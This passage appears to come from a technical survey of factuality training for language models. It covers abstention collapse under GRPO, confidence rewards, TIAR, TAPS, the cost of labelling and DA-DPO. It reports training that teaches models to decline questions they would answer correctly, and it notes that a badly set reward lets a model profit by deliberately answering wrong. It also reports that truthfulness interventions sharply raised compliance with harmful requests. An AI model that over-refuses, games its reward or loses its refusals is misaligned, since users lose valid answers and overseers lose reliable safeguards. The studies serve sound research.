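*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) argues that penalising errors can teach a model to decline every question, including those it would nearly always get right. A perfectly rational agent would follow the threshold rule, but according to the paper, the usual training method may not teach a model to do so.

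Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its training questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and that a wrong answer loses 4.5 points. The threshold for answering is 82%, so the model should answer the first half and decline the second. Answering an easy question scores 0.9 − 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one scores 0.2 − 4.5 × 0.8 = −3.4. A model that starts by answering nearly everything loses far more on the hard questions than it gains on the easy ones.

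This does harm only because the model cannot adjust its behaviour separately for each question. The same parameters affect many questions, so part of what it learns is a general tendency to decline. The losses on hard questions drive this tendency, and the model declines easy questions too.

One might expect the gains on easy questions, or the KL penalty, to bring the model back. Let *s* be the probability that the model answers a question, *v* the log-odds of answering, *v*₀ the log-odds under the reference model, and *q* the chance that its answer is right. In the simplest case, the training signal on *v* is

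$$s(1-s)\big[\,q-c(1-q)-\beta(v-v_0)\,\big]$$

The first part of the bracket is the average reward for answering, and the term with β is the pull of the KL penalty. Both are multiplied by *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. Once the model has nearly stopped answering, both the reward and the KL penalty have almost no effect. The average reward over all attempts rises from a negative number towards 0, so a developer watching it would see steady improvement.

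With GRPO, a group of eight abstentions provides no training signal, because all eight receive the same reward. Che and colleagues say that discarding such groups and sampling more prompts does not help, because the expected change per sampled response stays the same.

They also found that GRPO can cancel the effect of the chosen penalty. Suppose one of the eight responses is an answer and the rest are abstentions. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is one point or nine. When answers are this rare, the model in effect trains with a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%, whatever penalty the developer chose.

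To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, built so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token decided whether it would answer. They tested it on 500 other questions, which it answered correctly 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000.

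In a single run with the 7B version, the model collapsed just as quickly and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered on most questions, which agrees with the theory's prediction that escape is possible but slow. Few developers would keep training a model for that long after it stopped answering.

### Training confidence separately from answering

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence *r* between 0 and 1. With *Y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

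$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-r)^2$$

The squared term, known as the Brier score, is best on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. When the model is in use, a program withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold, which the developer can change without retraining.

The weight α on correctness has to be greater than 1. With α = 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average for reporting its confidence honestly, but could earn 1 by deliberately answering wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. With α = 2, the value in the experiments, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate error still earns 1.

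On the same mixture of questions, this reward raised the 1.5B model's coverage (the share of questions it answered) from 47% to around 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. A small classifier estimated confidence from the model's activations, so it is unknown whether confidence the model states in words would work as well. The model also had to choose between answering and refusing at its first token, and Che and colleagues did not test refusals in ordinary prose.

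They see no contradiction with TruthRL's success. TruthRL already uses a penalty of 1, so GRPO has nothing to erase, and with retrieved documents the model may be right often enough that answering everything doesn't lose points. The second explanation fits the results with retrieval better than those without it. Without retrieval, even the binary-reward Llama got only 42.8% of CRAG questions right, so answering every question would have lost points, yet TruthRL still answered 55% of them. Training therefore doesn't always collapse when answering everything loses points, at least within the length of an ordinary training run.

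The risk may still apply to larger models on hard questions. Che and colleagues count at least 33 leading models that gave more wrong answers than right ones on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from 2025.

### TIAR: adjusting the reward to the difficulty of the question

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, Pennsylvania State University, May 2026) still trains the model to abstain, but adjusts how strongly training encourages abstention according to how hard the question seems. It estimates difficulty from the group of responses sampled for each question. With *n*₊ right answers and *n*₋ wrong ones, the estimated chance of success is *p̂* = *n*₊/(*n*₊ + *n*₋). After GRPO computes the advantages as usual, TIAR adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of each abstention.

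In the earlier group with one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention, *p̂* is 1/3, so the abstention's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63. The adjustment is negative when the model's attempts at a question are mostly right. Pan and colleagues first tried putting the same adjustment into the reward, but this also changed the group's mean and so weakened the signal for rare correct answers, and average accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

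The TIAR paper argues that the ternary reward treats all questions as equally difficult. That is true of the reward but not of the advantage, which already depends on how many of the other responses in the group were right. TIAR's adjustment changes sign at the same 50% point, so it strengthens the effect the ternary reward already has. It also does nothing for a group in which every response abstains, where *p̂* is undefined, so it cannot recover a model that has collapsed into always abstaining.

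The evaluation used AbstentionBench, a collection of tests in which many questions have a false premise, lack necessary information or have no known answer. The main score, F₁, combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its abstentions that are justified. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TIAR scored higher than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, about as many as chance would produce. Average accuracy was 72.6% for TIAR and 72.7% for the ternary reward.

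The paper claims the best F₁ in five of six categories, which is true only if ties count and a lead on either of the two models is enough. The method has the best or equal-best score in two categories on Llama and in three on Qwen3-8B. Each result comes from a single run of 20 steps. An adjustment of 0.3 times the normal size did worse than both the full adjustment and no adjustment, which may be another sign that the differences between runs are mostly noise.

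### Abstention without abstention training

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked whether a model needs to learn to abstain. Their method, TAPS, first trains the model with GRPO only to answer correctly, using the binary reward that encourages guessing. A separate confidence estimator then decides which answers to withhold.

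Because a model can lower its error rate simply by answering less, Zhang and colleagues compare methods at the same coverage. If TruthRL answers 70% of the questions, they set TAPS's threshold so that it also answers 70%, then measure the error rate among the answers given. With *a* for coverage and *r*₀ for the original model's error rate, this is

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{r_0}{a}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-a}{a}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

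*G*_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. *G*_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the answers given. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the new system declines 30, including 24 of those 40. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. If training also corrects five more answers than it spoils, the error rate falls to 16%.

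Across three models and three sets of trivia questions, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a filter based on semantic entropy, applied to the original model without any training. TruthRL outperformed this filter because it gave better answers, not because it was better at deciding when to abstain.

The table compares each abstention method with two alternatives that estimate confidence using a probe on the model's activations, at the same coverage. UCPO, another online method, adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

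| Abstention method | Its own error rate | Original model with filter | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly did better than R-Tuning and UCPO, and so did the filter alone. TAPS's lead over TruthRL is small. It had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons with TruthRL and versions of it that use other abstention rewards, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. That average lead came entirely from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. TAPS was slightly worse on the two models without built-in reasoning.

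The stronger argument for TAPS is that it gives developers more control over when a model answers. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which should move the answering threshold from 25% to 75%. In eight of nine cases, however, coverage (the share of questions answered) varied by less than five percentage points. It varied by about 18 points in Wei and colleagues' own ablation on CRAG, but a developer would still have to train a new model for each setting. With TAPS, a developer can use the same model for a trivia game at one threshold and a medical service at another.

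TAPS depends on its filter, however. Training has taught the model to guess, which would be a problem for anyone who downloads it and uses it without the filter. The method is also better suited to questions with a single short answer. If a biography had 30 sound claims and one doubtful one, withholding the whole answer would be excessive, so the filter would have to work on individual claims.

### Weaker refusal of harmful requests

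Models also decline requests for safety reasons, and methods meant to make them more truthful can weaken this behaviour. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) applied two such methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct: inference-time intervention, which Tian and colleagues had compared with FactTune, and TruthX. Both methods shift a model's activations in a direction associated with truth. Both raised the model's score on TruthfulQA but also made it comply with more of the harmful requests in two safety tests, AdvBench and StrongReject.

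In another experiment, the researchers trained a small add-on to make the model give false answers, then applied it in reverse. The table shows the effect of increasing its strength.

| Strength of the reversed add-on | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful compliance: AdvBench | Harmful compliance: StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
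| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At the highest strength, accuracy nearly doubled, but the model complied with most of the harmful requests. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Some heads that contributed to false answers also contributed to refusals, and suppressing 20 of them sharply raised compliance with harmful requests.

These experiments changed the model's activations directly or used a small add-on trained on false answers, rather than DPO or reinforcement learning with a factuality reward. Such large interventions might also damage a model's behaviour in general, in which case the loss of refusals would not be specific to truthfulness. In ordinary factuality training, a KL penalty might limit the effect, and rewarding abstention could even make a model more likely to decline requests. But developers can't assume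 that either will happen, and IFEval and AlpacaEval are not designed to detect a loss of refusals. Testing the model on a set of harmful requests before and after factuality training would check for it more directly.

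## What preference data and factuality rewards cost

Open-ended answers need a checker for their claims, which may be a person, a commercial model, an open model on the developer's own hardware, or the model being trained. Automatic checks are now so cheap that the price of each call matters less than speed, hardware and the checker's mistakes.

### Human fact-checkers

Min and colleagues' human checks took about nine minutes and cost roughly $4 per biography. A developer could afford that for a test set, but hardly for online training. Meta's GRPO run scored 16,000 answers. At the same rate, checking them by hand would take 2,400 hours and cost $64,000. The Binary RAR runs in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* used 16 prompts per step with eight answers to each, and typically lasted 2,000 steps. Checking the resulting 256,000 answers by hand would take 38,400 hours and cost more than $1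 million.

Fact-checkers would also be too slow. Training can't move to the next step until the current step's answers have been scored. Even with 128 fact-checkers, one for each answer, every step would take nine minutes, and the waiting would add up to 300 hours over the run.

People are more useful for testing the finished model. Chen and colleagues skipped human testing, citing the cost of $4 per answer, but at that rate checking 100 answers from each of two models would cost $800. The models' answers cover many subjects and would probably take longer to check than a biography of someone with a Wikipedia page. Even at several times the price, the test would add little to the cost of a project that trains on dozens of GPUs.

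### Pricing automatic labels

The cost of labelling answers with a commercial model is roughly

$$\text{cost}=\text{prompts}\times\text{answers}\times\text{claims}\times\text{calls per claim}\times c,\qquad c=\frac{t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}+t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{10^6}$$

Here *c* is the price of one call, *t*_in and *t*_out are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes, and *p*_in and *p*_out are the prices per million tokens.

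FactTune-MC, which ranks biographies by the model's own confidence, used 296 prompts with ten biographies each. Llama-1's biographies averaged about 26 claims after SFT, so GPT-3.5 had to turn about 77,000 claims into questions. Llama-1 then had to answer each question 20 times, for a total of about 1.5 million samples.

The question-writing prompt that Tian and colleagues used is roughly 300 tokens long even for a short claim, because it contains worked examples about Hillary Clinton and LeBron James. GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026). If each question is 20 tokens long, one call costs $0.0004 and all 77,000 cost about $31. Splitting the biographies into claims adds perhaps $7, assuming one call per biography with 700 tokens in and 350 out.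 The total is $38, compared with nearly $12,000 for human checks of the same biographies, although the people would be judging truth and the commercial model only prepares the questions.

The cost depends heavily on the model and the month. The Indian Express's *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models* covers OpenAI's July 2026 price cuts. Mint's *OpenAI slashes GPT-5.6 Sol API pricing by over 20%* lists Anthropic's August prices, and Franzen's (2026) *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* gives OpenAI's September prices for its cheapest tier. The last column of the table shows what the 77,000 questions would cost at each price.

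| Model and date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before the July cut | $1.00 | $6.00 | $32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the July cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | $6 |
| GPT-6 Luna, September | $0.10 | $0.50 | $3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October | $1.00 | $5.00 | $31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, October | $2.00 | $10.00 | $62 |
| Claude Opus 5, August | $5.00 | $25.00 | $154 |
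| Claude Fable 5, August | $10.00 | $50.00 | $308 |

OpenAI's lowest tier became ten times cheaper for this job in about two months. Any estimate in dollars will soon be out of date, so the number of calls is more useful.

The table assumes that the model replies without reasoning first. If it wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each question, billed as output, the Terra figure would rise from $31 to about $220. The Indian Express reports that completing a task is getting more expensive even though token prices have fallen, and links this to usage-based pricing. But EconoTimes gives a price of only $0.05 per million tokens for input that Terra has cached from earlier calls. Most of the question-writing prompt never changes, so if the discount covered 230 of its 300 tokens, the cost would fall to about $14, ignoring any charge for storing the text.

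A local model generates the 1.5 million samples, so they take computing time but incur no fees. At ten tokens each, they total 15 million tokens, which a GPU generating 2,000 tokens a second would produce in about two hours.

FactTune-FS, which checks claims against Wikipedia, needs far fewer calls than FactTune-MC, which uses the model's own confidence. FactTune-FS doesn't need questions, and its local checker gives one verdict per claim, while FactTune-MC needs 20 answers. Using the model's confidence therefore takes more computation, but the developer doesn't have to find a reference text.

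### The GPT-4 variant that was too expensive

GPT-3.5 was worse than word matching at deciding which of the 20 answers mean the same thing. Tian and colleagues thought GPT-4 might make fewer mistakes, but they left it out because of its cost.

The number of calls explains why. If a program compares each new answer with one example from every existing group, it needs 19 comparisons when all 20 answers agree and 190 when they all differ. For 77,000 claims, that makes 1.5 million to 14.6 million calls. At 150 input tokens and five output tokens each, the calls would cost about $260 to $2,600 with Terra, many times the cost of writing the questions.

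This may also explain the figure of two million GPT-3.5 calls, which *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization* gave as a reason for leaving FactTune out of its comparison. By the formula above, writing questions for both the biographies and the medical answers takes only about 170,000 calls. The larger figure probably includes work that the standard version of FactTune does with the local model or word matching.

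### Checking answers during training

Chen and colleagues trained on 4,000 prompts with four answers each, so they had 16,000 answers to check. The original VeriScore code takes about two minutes per answer, so checking them all one after another would take about 22 days. Meta's version averages less than five seconds per answer, which would take about 22 hours at most.

The original code handles most steps in sequence, while Meta's version is faster because it does the same work in parallel. It sends all the sentences of an answer to the claim extractor together, then verifies all the claims together, and it starts new searches without waiting for earlier ones to finish. The fact-checker runs eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B on 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The GRPO run used another 32 H100s for training and eight for generating answers, so the fact-checker accounted for 44% of the GPUs used.

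If the checker processed one answer at a time for the full 22 hours, it would use about 710 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $2,100, or 13 cents an answer. The real figure is probably lower, because the server can process several answers at once. Searches are extra. The trained model averaged about 40 claims per answer on the test sets, and at that rate 16,000 answers would need around 640,000 Google searches.

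Each online run needed 16,000 checks, while DPO needed 40,000 because the Meta group sampled ten answers for each of the same 4,000 prompts to build the preference pairs. But a developer can run the DPO checks before training, on whatever hardware is available, and reuse the scores in later runs. An online run produces new answers each time, so the five reward settings in Meta's ablation needed five separate sets of checks. The training GPUs also sit idle if the checker falls behind.

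### One pass per answer

Binary RAR reduces computation as well as waiting time. Its verifier reads each answer once, alongside about 4,100 tokens of evidence. The VeriScore reward in the same experiments retrieves four passages of 256 tokens for each claim. An answer with 20 claims therefore requires about 20,500 tokens of evidence, much of it probably repeated.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports that checking in one pass gives two to four times the throughput, depending on answer length. The verifier runs as four copies of Qwen3-32B on eight H100s. Because the researchers searched the web once per prompt before training, the number of searches does not grow with the number of answers or claims. They acknowledge that the stored pages may not contain everything needed to judge a new answer.

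A commercial model could do the same job for a modest fee. Each prompt, including the instructions and the answer, might be 5,200 tokens long, and each verdict 60 tokens. At those lengths, Terra would cost about half a cent per check, or $1,400 for all 256,000 answers, and GPT-6 Luna would cost about $140 in total. The provider's speed and rate limits may matter more than the fee.

With a binary reward, some of these checks are wasted on groups in which every answer earns the same reward. If each answer independently has a chance *q* of earning the point, the share of useful groups of *n* answers is

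$$1-q^n-(1-q)^n$$

With eight answers per group, 94% of groups are useful when *q* is 0.3, but only 34% are when it is 0.05. Each useful group therefore takes about 8.5 checks at the higher value and 24 at the lower. Answers to one prompt often share the same mistake, so the real waste is likely to be greater. The researchers did not try SFT or DPO with the binary reward because generating the data would have been inefficient.

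### Doing without a stronger model

Some methods avoid paying a commercial provider by having the model label its own answers. FLAME's self-grading baseline produced about 240,000 grades without a fee, but each required a call to a 70-billion-parameter model. The grades measured general quality, so FLAME still needed a separate check against Wikipedia.

Self-evaluation, in which the model judges whether its own claim is true, needs one model call per claim, while FactTune-MC needs 20. But Zhang and colleagues first had to train the model to judge claims, using about 2.47 million answers to questions with known answers. With that training included, self-evaluation needs fewer total calls than FactTune-MC only after about 130,000 claims, or some 6,000 biographies of the length their model wrote. It also cannot reliably catch false claims that the model has learned as fact.

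Tian and colleagues tested a version of FactTune-MC that needs no outside model. A small program picks out the names, dates and places in a biography, and the language model resamples each one in its original position. With 12 samples each, the share of correct claims in biographies was 0.693, compared with 0.840 when GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and wrote the questions. On medical questions, both versions scored 0.673. The loss on biographies is large, and avoiding GPT-3.5 would save less than $40 at current prices.

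Open verifiers such as Qwen3-32B are a better compromise for a developer who has the GPUs. They carry no fee per call, and the developer can keep using the same version for as long as necessary, whereas a provider can withdraw a commercial model, as happened with FLAME's original judge. However, an open verifier may be less accurate than the best commercial models, and its hardware costs money even when idle.

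### DA-DPO: reusing pairs for models that read images

Another way to save money is to get more out of existing preference pairs. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, January 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. For these models, a hallucination is usually a description of something the image doesn't show.

They found that DPO fits easy pairs, in which the rejected answer is obviously wrong, much better than hard ones. Their method estimates how easy each pair is by scoring both answers with two existing models. CLIP measures how well each answer matches the image, and LLaVA, a language model that reads images, gives the probability of each answer. A large gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers means an easy pair. The method converts the two models' gaps to a scale from 0 to 1, takes a weighted average, adds 1, and multiplies β in the DPO loss by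 the result.

Suppose β is 0.2, and the multiplier is 1.85 for an easy pair and 1.15 for a hard one. At the start of training, the easy pair has more influence because its β is larger after multiplying. By the time the gap between the log-ratios reaches 10 for both pairs, the hard pair has more than twice the influence of the easy one, so training stops widening the gap for easy pairs sooner.

Qiu and colleagues estimate how many hours an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, would need to score 180,000 preference pairs. Training a reward model would take 241.9 hours and applying it another 40. Their method, DA-DPO, instead uses CLIP, which takes 0.7 hours, and LLaVA, which takes 40, so its total is about 86% lower. Ordinary DPO doesn't require scoring, so DA-DPO adds about 41 hours to it. DA-DPO also creates no new pairs, so someone still has to pay for the original ones.

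The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. AMBER measures the share of image descriptions that contain a hallucination. LLaVA-Bench tests instruction following and question answering on images. GQA and SEED-Bench test visual understanding more broadly.

| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | LLaVA-Bench | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 63.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 35.7% | 70.5 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
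| DPO, β = 0.2 | 30.0% | – | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| DA-DPO, β = 0.2 | 28.0% | 75.4 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

The main comparison in the DA-DPO paper is with DPO at β = 0.1, which makes DA-DPO's gain look larger than it is. Doubling DPO's β to 0.2 achieves most of the same drop in hallucinations and recovery on GQA. DA-DPO's clearest advantage is on SEED-Bench, where it stays close to the model's score before preference training, while DPO does much worse at every β tested.

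The effect on instruction following varies by model. The LLaVA-Bench score rose for LLaVA-1.5-7B but fell from 80.0 to 73.7 for the newer LLaVA-OneVision, about as much as with ordinary DPO. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 tasks, so small differences in score are weak evidence.

One side experiment suggests that developers may be buying more preference pairs than they need. Qiu and colleagues sorted their data by difficulty, split it into quarters, and trained LLaVA with ordinary DPO on each quarter separately. The hallucination rate ranged from 30.5% to 38.9% across the quarters, compared with 35.7% for DPO on the full set. Pairs of moderate difficulty gave the best results. The researchers suspect that the hardest quarter includes mislabelled pairs whose rejected answer is correct.

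### Inherited errors

Labels that cost little can do harm if they are wrong, and a developer who looks only at the price per check would miss this. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are error-free, and the verifier accepts 90% of those but also 20% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 answers, it rewards 27 error-free ones and 14 flawed ones, so about a third of the rewarded answers contain an error.

Labelling more answers helps when the labeller's errors are random, but not when the labeller keeps making the same mistake. The same applies to style, and Chen and colleagues warn that their model may have learned VeriScore's biases.

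A small human audit can estimate how many rewarded answers are flawed. Checking 100 of them at $4 each would cost $400. If a third were flawed, the estimate would be accurate to within about nine percentage points, which is enough to decide whether a better verifier is worth its price.

### Providers' terms

A commercial provider's terms may restrict the use of its model's outputs for training, particularly for training a competing model. F-DPO is more exposed to such restrictions than FactTune because its preference pairs include answers that another language model rewrote to contain errors. In FactTune, GPT-3.5 only prepares claims and questions, but its output still affects which answers the trained model learns to prefer. Whether a restriction covers that indirect use depends on its wording.

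Terms of service differ between providers and can change, so a developer should read the current version before collecting labels. Finding a problem afterwards could mean relabelling the whole dataset and repeating the training run. Using an open verifier avoids a commercial provider's terms, but open models have their own licences, some of which also set conditions on using outputs.
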